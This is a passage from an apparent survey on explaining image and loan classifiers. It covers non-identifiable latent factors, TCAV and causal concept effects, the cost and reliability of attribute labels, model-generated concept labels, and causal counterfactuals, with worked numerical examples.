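Each new factor has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is −sin θ·cos θ + sin θ·cos θ = 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so α′ and β′ are again independent standard normals. A generator that reverses the rotation before drawing the image produces the same collection of images as the original generator, so collecting more data would not show which pair is right.

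For the correlated loan applicants, the generator with the highest C was x1 = 0.87·α + 0.5·β and x2 = β, where x1 is income and x2 is debt. Rotating its factors by 30 degrees gives x1 = α′ and x2 = 0.5·α′ + 0.87·β′, which matches the true equation for debt. Both generators produce the same applicants, but income influences debt only in the second.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, point out that VAEs share this problem with linear models and have many others. Non-normal factors solve it only if the generator is restricted, for example to linear functions. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, give an example with two factors spread evenly over a square from −1 to 1. Inside a circle of radius 0.9, they rotate each point around the centre by an angle that shrinks to zero at the circle's edge. A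 point at distance 0.4 rotates by 103 degrees. The points still fill the square evenly, but each new factor mixes both old ones. The example contradicted a uniqueness theorem that Wang and Jordan had posted in 2021, and Wang and Jordan then added an assumption to the theorem.

### The impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in general in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be recombined in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one and the data keep the same distribution. A method that uses only the data and recovers one set of factors perfectly has therefore failed to recover the others. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that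 this is true even with infinite data.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images might have structure that lets a method find the right factors anyway. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six kinds of VAE, six regularization strengths, seven datasets with known factors, and 50 random seeds for each combination. They scored how well each model separated the known factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed.

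Choosing good settings also required labels. Settings chosen with labels matched or beat a random model in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset and score, but in only 59.3% on a different dataset. Even with the right settings, telling a good run from a bad one required labels.

The causal interpretation of the 2020 method requires independent factors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest encouraging independence more strongly, but this may not make the factors of real images independent. With stronger regularization, the factor values sampled from the encoder became less correlated, but for most methods the encoder's average values, which researchers usually use to describe an image, became more correlated.

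Later research mostly restricted the generator or added information about the factors.

### What the classifier's output settles

The 2020 objective also uses the classifier's probabilities, which rule out some rotations. In the first loan generator, α determines the score completely. After the 30-degree rotation, the score is 1.5·α′ − 0.87·β′, and α′ accounts for only 75% of its variance. C is therefore lower for the rotated generator, so training favors the first one.

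This doesn't help separate relevant factors from one another. Suppose grey hair (h) and wrinkles (w) are independent standard normals, and a classifier outputs "older" exactly when both are above zero. One generator uses h and w as its α factors. Another uses their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The table gives the mutual information with the output, in bits.

| α factors | First alone | Second alone | Both together |
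|---|---|---|---|
| h and w | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| (h + w)/√2 and (h − w)/√2 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

C, in the last column, is the same for both generators because either pair of factors determines the output. The realism term is also the same for both, because they produce the same faces. But in the second generator, one factor adds both grey hair and wrinkles, and the other adds grey hair while smoothing wrinkles.

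O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analyse a variant of C that averages the influence of the single factors. Here it would be higher for h and w (0.31) than for the mixed pair (0.27). But if the classifier output "older" whenever h + w was above zero, it would be higher for the mixed pair (0.50) than for h and w (0.28). Maximising this variant therefore selects factors that suit the classifier's formula, and people may have no words for them.

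Even relevant and irrelevant factors may not be fully separated. If two β factors control a digit's thickness and slant, a generator can rotate the pair by an angle that depends on α. For every value of α, the rotated factors are still independent standard normals, and the classifier ignores both, so C and the match to the data are unchanged. But changing α while holding the rotated pair fixed now alters the digit's thickness and slant as well as closing the loop of a 3. In the 2020 experiment, changing α did not affect thickness or slant. The objective doesn't guarantee this, so it was probably due to what Locatello and colleagues call inductive biases, such as a network's tendency to learn simple functions.

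### Conditions that make discovered directions unique

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) start from an existing encoder, such as the layers of a classifier before its final decision. The encoder turns an image into an embedding e, a list of K numbers. They assume that e is a linear mix of the image's true components z, so that e = D·z. A method must then find a matrix M such that each entry of M·e matches one true component, in any order and at any scale.

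The next table shows when four methods can guarantee this. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are classical, and the other two are new. All four need the activations, and the new ones also need gradients of the embedding with respect to the pixels.

| Method | Distribution of the components | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | uncorrelated, unequal variances | the embedding stores them in perpendicular directions |
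| ICA | independent, at most one normal | none |
| Disjoint mechanisms (DMA) | any | each component changes its own pixels |
| Independent mechanisms (IMA) | any | effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative strengths vary between images |

The new methods also assume that the encoder ignores any change in an image that the components can't produce.

Suppose z1 brightens only pixel 1, and z2 brightens only pixel 2 by the same amount. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mixed factors z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are also perpendicular, so IMA can't reject them. DMA rejects the mixture because it compares the gradients' absolute values, which overlap completely. In practice, DMA adjusts M by gradient descent to reduce the average overlap over many images.

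Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on Shapes3D, a set of drawings of geometric shapes with six known components, which they correlated two at a time. A score of 1 means that directions and components match one to one, with each direction predicting its own component. With floor and background colour correlated, the factors of one VAE scored 0.50, and applying DMA to its embedding raised the score to 0.64, the 29% improvement mentioned in the abstract. Across all 12 combinations of VAE and correlated pair, DMA's median improvement was 8%, and in one case the score fell by 22%.

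The scores were lower for a network trained only to classify these drawings, which is the case that matters most for post-hoc explanation. When the components were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37. At a moderately strong correlation, DMA scored 0.39, PCA 0.37 and ICA 0.31. So the best method depends on whether the components are correlated, which a user without labels may not know.

Leemann and colleagues also applied DMA to a ResNet50 trained on photographs of birds, and one of the 30 directions it found ordered the birds from black to white. The photographs have no known set of true components, so nobody can say how many of the directions are correct. They acknowledge that most practical cases don't strictly meet their conditions.

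### Side information that restores uniqueness

Instead of restricting the generator, a method can use some information about the factors, and a small number of labels can be enough. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports competitive results with about 100 labelled examples, though its method also needs at least the causal order of the factors. The paper proves that methods that assume independent factors fail when the true factors influence one another, even with labels. For example, income and debt are correlated, so two independent factors can't equal them.

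Data collected in a particular way can also serve as side information in place of labels. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data* (Welch, Zhang and Uhler, 2024) summarizes what earlier work could recover about factors that influence one another. Each result has further conditions, for example on how the factors combine to produce the data.

| Data | What the theorems guarantee |
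|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs, such as one scene before and after a factor changes | the full causal graph |
| Interventions that cut a factor off from its usual causes | the full causal graph |
| Interventions that only alter how a factor responds to its causes | which factors influence which, directly or indirectly |
| Several views of the same examples | blocks of factors |
| Observation only, with curved causal equations, normal noise and linear mixing | layers of the causal graph |

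The last row is their own result. If debt depended nonlinearly on income, they could recover income up to scale, because nothing in the model influences it, but the debt factor they recovered could still contain an unknown amount of income.

Interventions give strong guarantees, but it is awkward to assume they are available. Welch and colleagues mention the objection that a factor someone can intervene on directly is no longer latent. For example, an auditor who can photograph the same person with and without glasses already suspects that glasses matter.

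### Features of language models

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for factors inside language models. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Most sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features are unique under conditions that include few features per example, little co-occurrence between features, and nearly perpendicular directions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether trained autoencoders meet the conditions for uniqueness.

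In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (December 2025) tested features learned without labels on sentences with known properties. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to only one concept, but a concept was usually spread over many features. A simple classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy levelled off. Linear classifiers trained with the labels tracked the concepts more closely than the autoencoder features did.

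These results are correlations, so the study also intervened on the features. For each concept value, such as past tense, it set the most correlated feature to five times that feature's maximum and measured the change in the log-odds of every value. Selectivity is the effect on the intended value divided by the total effect on the values of the other concepts. The table shows averages for autoencoders trained on data in which the concepts were almost uncorrelated.

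| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SSAE, trained on differences between paired sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The denominator sums seven to nine values, so these numbers look worse than they are. A selectivity of 0.25 corresponds to an average side effect about half as large as the intended effect, and 0.84 to one about 15% as large. Still, a feature that appears to stand for tense can noticeably change sentiment.

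Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. The choice of feature may be part of the problem, because other research has found that the features that detect a concept rarely control it in the output. The tests used artificial sentences and a small number of concepts, so it's hard to say how often these side effects occur in ordinary text.

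As theory predicts, the features the SSAE learned from paired examples tracked the concepts just as well when two concepts always occurred together in the training data. But the SSAE's selectivity was lower than the Top-K autoencoder's in both language models.

### Who names the factors?

Even a unique factor is only a number, so a person has to name it by looking at a sweep (a row of images in which only that factor changes) and deciding what the images have in common. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues write that better ways of communicating the factors to people would improve their explanations.

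*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) tested how well people understood a model by asking them to adjust its factors until its output matched a target. The differences were largest between plain autoencoders and models whose factors were the true ones or had been learned with some labels. This suggests that mixed factors are harder to use as well as harder to name. By contrast, the coordinate that participants in StylEx's study all described as "glasses" changed one visible thing.

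Researchers increasingly leave naming to pretrained models. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, converts the images into embeddings.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the images that contain the unnamed concept from the others.
3. CLIP converts 20,000 common English words into embeddings of the same kind.
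4. The linear classifier scores every word, and the word with the highest score becomes the name.

The naming model always produces a name, because one of the 20,000 words will score highest even if none fits. It might label the mixed factor (h + w)/√2 "elderly", which sounds right but hides that the classifier needs two separate cues. It would also give a name to the factor (h − w)/√2, which no ordinary word describes.

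Some procedures filter the factors before naming them. *ConceptScope* (2025) discards features that never respond strongly or that respond to too many images, which leaves 3,103 features, about 10% of the original set. It then uses a multimodal language model to name them. Naming a fine-grained feature can also require information about its parent concept. In *CFM* (2026), the feature for "baked potato" encodes only the difference from its parent concept, "potatoes", so the method adds the parent's direction back before it searches for a name.

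In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated labels for 100 concepts without knowing who had written them. Labels written by a language model scored 3.98 on average and labels written by other people scored 3.50, both far above labels taken from similar concepts. Language models therefore seem to be at least as good as people at describing a set of examples. But the ratings don't measure how often labels are wrong, and a label can describe the examples well without describing what the factor does in the model.

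*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) warns that generated names can sound plausible when the evidence is weak. It checks separately whether the displayed examples support a factor's name and whether changing the factor changes the prediction. Researchers need labels to count wrong names. *DisParQ* (2026), for instance, learns its concepts without text but checks their names against labelled objects and parts.

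*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) instead ties each factor to a phrase, such as "tuning pegs", from the start, so that the factor marks the same part in every photograph. An unnamed factor, according to the paper, may highlight the body of a guitar in one photograph and the fretboard in another. The paper's method did best in tests that inserted concepts, but FACE, which leaves its factors unnamed, did best in tests that deleted them. Words may therefore leave out something that the classifier uses.

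### Useful without a name

A factor learned without labels can arguably be useful even if it has no name. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues aim only to separate the factors that affect the classifier's output from those that don't, and they don't generally expect their factors to match meaningful features.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that this reply works when a task has a unique answer, meaning that every model that fits the data equally well gives the same one, even if the models' factors differ. In the example of grey hair and wrinkles, the joint influence is 0.81 bits for both pairs of factors. A search for the nearest counterfactual would also return the same face for both, because rotating the factors doesn't change straight-line distances. But the question of which single factor matters most has no unique answer, because the factors tie in one pair and one clearly matters more in the other.

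A developer who wants test images that flip a decision can therefore use unnamed factors, but an auditor reporting whether a classifier relies on gender needs a factor that represents only gender and has to know which factor that is.

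## Methods that need labelled attributes

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on gender can start with photographs that people have labelled by gender. Because the attribute is named in advance, nobody has to work out afterwards what a factor stands for. The auditor still has to measure how the classifier responds to the attribute, and labels alone don't guarantee a correct measurement.

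### TCAV step by step

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, represents an attribute as a direction in a network's activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use it to ask, for example, whether a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes:

1. The user collects images that show the attribute, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images.
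2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations in one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each photograph x of a zebra, the user computes how fast the zebra score h rises when the activations a(x) move along v. This directional derivative is S(x) = ∇h(a(x))·v.
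5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has two numbers and v is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1) for one photograph, S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. If the gradient is (0.5, −1) for another, S is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If S is positive for 90 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a network whose zebra score hardly changes along v can get the same TCAV score as one whose zebra score changes a lot.

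The third step needs activations and the fourth needs gradients, so labels alone are not enough. But TCAV doesn't need many labels. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per attribute from a search engine, which was enough to show that arms mattered more to the network's prediction than the other attributes they tried.

Any two sets of images will produce a direction, even if both sets are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard an attribute unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. For zebras, this test removed the attribute "dotted", which had scored high in one layer.

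The significance test protects against chance results, but the example images may share something besides the intended attribute. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to the attribute "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example images wore suits and ties.

### Red bars and green bars

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, show how badly this can go wrong. They define the effect of an attribute C on a classifier f as

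CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image and E is an average over images. The first term is the classifier's average output when every image has the attribute, whatever else it shows. The second is the average when no image has it.

In their experiment, each image contains one red or green bar, which is horizontal in one class and vertical in the other. They first trained a network on images with equal numbers of red and green bars in each class. Colour had no effect on this network, and they report a TCAV score of zero for colour.

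They then made 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars red. Given enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, and changing only the colour of a bar did not change the prediction. The true effect of colour was therefore zero, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

Simply comparing red images with green ones would also have been misleading. If the classes are equally large and the network makes no mistakes, its average output for "horizontal" is 0.9 on red bars and 0.1 on green bars. This gap of 0.8 comes entirely from the correlation between colour and orientation in the data.

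Goyal and colleagues think the same correlation probably caused TCAV's error. If the red examples come from this dataset, nine out of ten are horizontal, so the direction that separates red from green may largely be the direction for "horizontal". Using red examples with equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars might have solved the problem, but the user would then need to know which other property to balance and have labels for it too.

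TCAV did better in a test by Kim and colleagues where the examples separated the attributes. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. They tested what each network relied on by measuring its accuracy on photographs without captions. All four networks relied mostly on the picture for cabs, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. The examples for "caption" showed captions on top of randomly shuffled pixels, so they contained no recognisable cab or cucumber.

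Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps for two of these networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were to each network. The participants answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Estimating the effect from generated images

Anyone who draws the bars can also recolour them, but adding glasses to a photograph of a face is harder. Goyal and colleagues use a conditional VAE, which receives two labels with every training image, one for the class and one for the attribute. After training, the user can switch the attribute input while keeping the class and the latent factors fixed. There are two ways to estimate the effect:

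- *Decoder only.* Draw latent factors at random, generate one image with the attribute and one without it, and submit both to the classifier. Average the difference in output over many draws.
- *Encoder and decoder.* Encode a real image, generate a version with the attribute reversed, and compare the classifier's outputs for the real image and the generated one.

Both methods only query the classifier, so unlike TCAV they don't need its activations or gradients. However, they need many more labels than TCAV does, because every image used to train the VAE must be labelled.

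The table compares the estimates with true effects for bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into some of the photographs, so they could remove it. The percentages give the share of images in each of the two classes that have the attribute.

| Images | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Comparison without intervention | TCAV score |
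|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The TCAV score measures a share of images rather than the size of an effect, so it shouldn't match the first column exactly. But a user who saw 0.76 in the first row would be unlikely to conclude that colour had no effect. The decoder-only estimates are all within about 0.05 of the truth. The estimates that also use the encoder are much worse in several rows, and the one in the third row almost misses the effect.

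For real faces there is no true effect to compare with, so Goyal and colleagues used StarGAN, another generative model, to change hair colour and treated its result as an approximation of the truth. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the effect of blonde hair on perceived gender was 0.52 with StarGAN, 0.59 with the decoder alone, and 0.51 with the encoder and decoder together. The close match between StarGAN and the encoder-decoder method is weaker evidence than the results for bars, because StarGAN also edits the test images and could make similar mistakes.

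They suggest two checks for users who don't know the true effect. If the class itself is used as the attribute, the estimated effect should be large. If the attribute is a random label unrelated to the image, the estimated effect should be about zero. On coloured digits, the first check gave 0.152, out of a possible 0.2 or so, and the second gave 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are substantially wrong, but estimates can pass both and still be wrong.

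CaCE assumes that one attribute can change while all the others stay the same. This is impossible when attributes exclude each other, as black hair and blonde hair do. CaCE also leaves out effects that pass from one attribute to another, because measuring them requires a causal graph.

### What the labels cost

CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, contains 11,788 images of 200 species. Each image is labelled for 312 attributes, such as "has wing color: blue", for a total of about 3.7 million labels. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled for 40 attributes, for a total of about 8 million labels.

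*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of how long labelling takes. Participants typically spent 46 seconds on an image with 32 attributes, or about 1.4 seconds per attribute. At that speed, labelling CUB once would take about 1,475 hours and cost about $17,700 at the participants' wage of $12 an hour. CelebA would take about 3,200 hours. But the participants found only 57% of the attributes that were present, so careful labelling would cost more. Attributes that only a specialist can recognise, such as signs of eye disease, would cost even more to label.

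Even paid labels can be unreliable. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each CUB image and rated how certain each label was. With only one worker per image, researchers can't measure how often two people would disagree about the same photograph.

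Saralajew and colleagues instead compared the workers' labels with the species-level labels that most research uses. In the species-level version, an attribute counts as present in every photograph of a species if the workers marked it in most of them. The two versions agree on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Agreement rises only to 84% for the labels that workers were most certain of, so uncertainty can't be the main reason for the disagreement. Often the labels differ because the relevant part of the bird isn't visible, or because males and females of a species look different. Workers also make mistakes. One marked body and tail attributes in a photograph that showed only the bird's head.

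Species-level labels look cleaner but give little information about the individual photograph. A model that recognises the species can predict every attribute correctly without detecting any of them in the image. Saralajew and colleagues found something close to this in concept-bottleneck models trained on such labels, where the score for a body, wing or tail attribute often depended on the bird's head.

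### The same classifier, explained with different images

The labelled images don't have to come from the classifier's training data, and in practice users use whatever labelled images are available. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). In their simplest method, they fitted a linear model to predict the classifier's output from the attribute labels. The most important attributes for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

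They also used NetDissect, which names individual neurons after the attributes they respond to. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names with the two datasets. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

One study computed TCAV directions for 32 attributes separately on two datasets and measured the cosine similarity between each attribute's two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was only about 0.08, even though the linear classifiers separated images with and without the attribute well in both datasets. A layer with hundreds of activations can have many directions that separate the same examples, so good separation doesn't show which of them the network uses.

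Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the classifier's training data, but acknowledge that few labelled datasets exist.

### Attributes that are too hard or too many

Explaining a network's "bathroom" prediction by the presence of a toilet assumes that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear model to detect each attribute from the features of a standard image network. They scored attributes and classes by average precision, adjusted for how common each one is. "Bathroom" scored 43%, but all five attributes in its explanation scored lower, from 40% for toilet to 10% for screen door. The median was 7.6% for the attributes in their scene data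 and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, the medians were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for classes.

They conclude that explanations should only use attributes that are easier to learn than the class. The comparison is somewhat biased against the attributes, because a whole network was trained on the scene classes with far more images. Still, a network that barely detects screen doors probably doesn't use them to recognise bathrooms, yet an explanation could include screen doors because the two are correlated in the labelled images.

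People can also handle only a limited number of attributes. In the same study, 125 participants marked the attributes they saw in an image, then used an explanation to guess which of four classes the classifier had predicted.

| Explanation | Attributes recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 attributes | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
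| 32 attributes | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| 10 example images, no attributes | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Participants did almost no better with the attributes than with example images, which were also quicker to use. When asked about the trade-off between simplicity and correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 attributes, and 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using at most 32 attributes, whereas CUB has almost ten times as many. They note that a developer looking for faults might accept more than 32.

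### When an important attribute is missing

A short list of attributes is easier to read but more likely to omit something the classifier uses. For CUB, even the long list is incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues trained models to identify the species from the workers' labels alone, and the best was right 37.5% of the time, whereas common concept-bottleneck models that take the image as input exceed 70%. They note that label noise accounts for part of the gap.

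Leaving an attribute unlabelled can distort the estimated effects of labelled attributes. Suppose that in every class, 80% of the faces with glasses and 20% of those without have grey hair. The classifier outputs 1 for grey hair and 0 otherwise, and only glasses are labelled. A conditional VAE that reproduced these data perfectly would also give grey hair to 80% of the faces it generates with glasses and 20% of those without. The estimated effect of glasses would then be 0.6, although the true effect is zero.

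The experiments with bars and rooms don't test for this problem, because the attribute in them was correlated only with the class, which the VAE received as an input. Goyal and colleagues state that their method assumes no serious hidden confounding and that data alone can't confirm this assumption.

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, include hidden causes and missing attributes in their causal graph. The class influences the attributes, and both influence the image. The direct arrow from class to image stands for everything that the attribute list leaves out. A hidden cause, such as lighting, affects both the image and the annotator's labels. If this cause is independent of the class, averaging an attribute's labels over a whole class removes the differences it makes between images. The procedure is:

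1. Replace the attribute labels of every image with the averages for its class.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image.
3. Train a second model to predict the class from the predicted attributes.
4. Optionally, train another network to predict the remaining errors directly from the image. The gain in accuracy measures how incomplete the attribute list is.

In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, reflections led the annotator to label the bird's back as green with full certainty (1.0). The species average was 0.12, and the trained network predicted 0.11 for this image. Across CUB, the true species was among the model's top five predictions in 49.3% of cases with the procedure and 39.5% without it.

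Bahadori and Heckerman propose using the averaged labels for TCAV as well, though their experiments cover only concept-bottleneck models. The averages wouldn't have helped with the coloured bars, because every horizontal bar would get a "red" label of 0.9 and every vertical bar 0.1, making colour indistinguishable from orientation. The method removes causes that are unrelated to the class, but here colour is correlated with the class itself. Backgrounds may cause the same difficulty with birds, since many species have a typical habitat. The averages also closely resemble the species-level labels that Saralajew and colleagues criticise. The fourth step can show that something is missing, but a person still has to find out what.

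### Replacing the annotators with a model

Since 2023, many researchers have used pretrained models to write the attribute list and label the images. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen et al., 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its broader categories. It then removes attributes that are too long, nearly repeat a class name or another attribute, or don't seem to occur in the images. CLIP scores how well each remaining attribute matches each image. These scores replace human labels when training a layer with one output per attribute. A final layer predicts the class from those outputs.

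The whole process took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics card, compared with the 1,475 hours of human work estimated above for CUB. The resulting classifier was 74.3% accurate on CUB, while the ordinary network was 76.7% accurate. Because the method replaces the network's final layer, its explanations apply to the new classifier, not the original. But the same CLIP scores could supply the examples for TCAV or the labels for a conditional VAE.

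Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured how well such labels agree with human ones. Besides CLIP, they tested Grounding DINO, which finds described objects in an image, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. In the next table, the first number in each cell is precision, the share of attributes marked by the model that are also in the reference labels. The second is recall, the share of attributes in the reference labels that the model also marked.

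| Annotating model | Computer-drawn shapes | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Agreement was worst on simple drawings, even though a person would make hardly any mistakes on them. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings differ too much from the models' training images. For CUB they used the reduced list of 112 attributes, which normally comes with species-level labels, so high agreement there may not mean that the model detected the attribute in the photograph. They also chose fairly small models to limit computation, and larger ones might do better.

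An accurate final classifier doesn't show that the attribute labels are good, because attributes can carry enough information to predict the class even when they don't mean what their names suggest. On CUB, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues predicted species almost as well as a concept-bottleneck model trained on human labels, with an F1 score of 0.68 compared with 0.69. But on a measure of attribute accuracy, it scored 0.25 and the concept-bottleneck model scored 0.91.

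A pretrained model may also make the same mistake in every image. In Debole and colleagues' tests on CelebA, the attributes "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" became heavily mixed with others when LLaVA supplied the labels. If an annotating model associates lipstick with women in general, an explanation based on its labels could present lipstick as the cause when the classifier is responding to gender. Labelling more images with the same model would not correct this.

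Errors in automatically generated labels can't be measured without human labels to compare them with. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a chest X-ray dataset for which GPT-4o proposed the attributes and a medical version of CLIP scored each image on them. An algorithm then divided the scores for each attribute into two groups, present and absent. The algorithm produces two groups even if the scores are unrelated to the attribute.

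Automatic lists also tend to be long. Oikarinen and colleagues' classifier for ImageNet used 4,505 attributes. *AnyBottle* (2026) addresses this by starting with a few attributes and adding the one that best explains the current errors. Another successor, *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), predicts where in the image each attribute appears, so a viewer can at least check whether "beak" refers to the beak.

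A small number of human labels can improve considerably on model labels. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) have people label a few images, then spread those labels to images that a vision-language model represents in a similar way. Their attributes were more accurate than those based on model labels alone, even when people labelled only 1% of the data. Labelling 1% of CUB would take about 15 hours at the speed estimated above. The method also estimates the uncertainty of each attribute, so annotators can see where more labels would help most.

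### Putting a doctor's question to a network

Labelled attributes are most useful to someone who already knows what question to ask. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors assign these grades by looking for specific signs, so the researchers could choose the attributes in advance and compare the results with medical practice. TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use for grade 4 and a low score to an irrelevant sign.

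For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 also scored fairly high. This result suggested a test that didn't depend on TCAV. If the network gave too much weight to these aneurysms, it should sometimes mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and it often did. The doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight when judging grade 1.

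The errors are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because the aneurysms might occur together with another sign that the network responds to. As with the coloured bars, the direct test would be to add or remove only the aneurysms and query the network again. A doctor would know exactly what to change because the attribute is named.

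## Methods that need a causal graph

Changing one feature of a person's life usually changes others. If the loan applicant with x1 = −1 and x2 = 0 raises her income (x1), her debt (x2) will rise too. A causal counterfactual describes what her features would have been after an intervention, including these knock-on changes. Computing it requires a causal graph and, for an exact answer, the equations that relate each feature to its causes.

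### Infer the noise, intervene, propagate

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, divides the computation into three steps. Suppose the applicant raises x1 by 1:

1. *Infer the noise.* Solving x2 = 0.5·x1 + u for this applicant gives u = 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. She has 0.5 more debt than is typical for her income.
2. *Intervene.* Set x1 to 0, regardless of what normally determines it.
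3. *Propagate.* Recompute everything downstream of x1 with the same noise. Her debt becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

Her new score is 2 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and her probability of approval is 0.38, so the bank would refuse her again. Each unit of income adds 2 to the score directly but subtracts 0.5 through debt. The net gain is 1.5 per unit, so her income must rise by 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 units.

The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed starts from the desired output and looks for a nearby input that produces it. One such input is (0, 0). A person with those features would be on the boundary, but this applicant can't acquire them just by earning more. Parafita and Vitrià point out another problem with treating the search result as a reason. The new input may contain changes that only accompany the real cause, and nothing in it distinguishes those changes from the cause.

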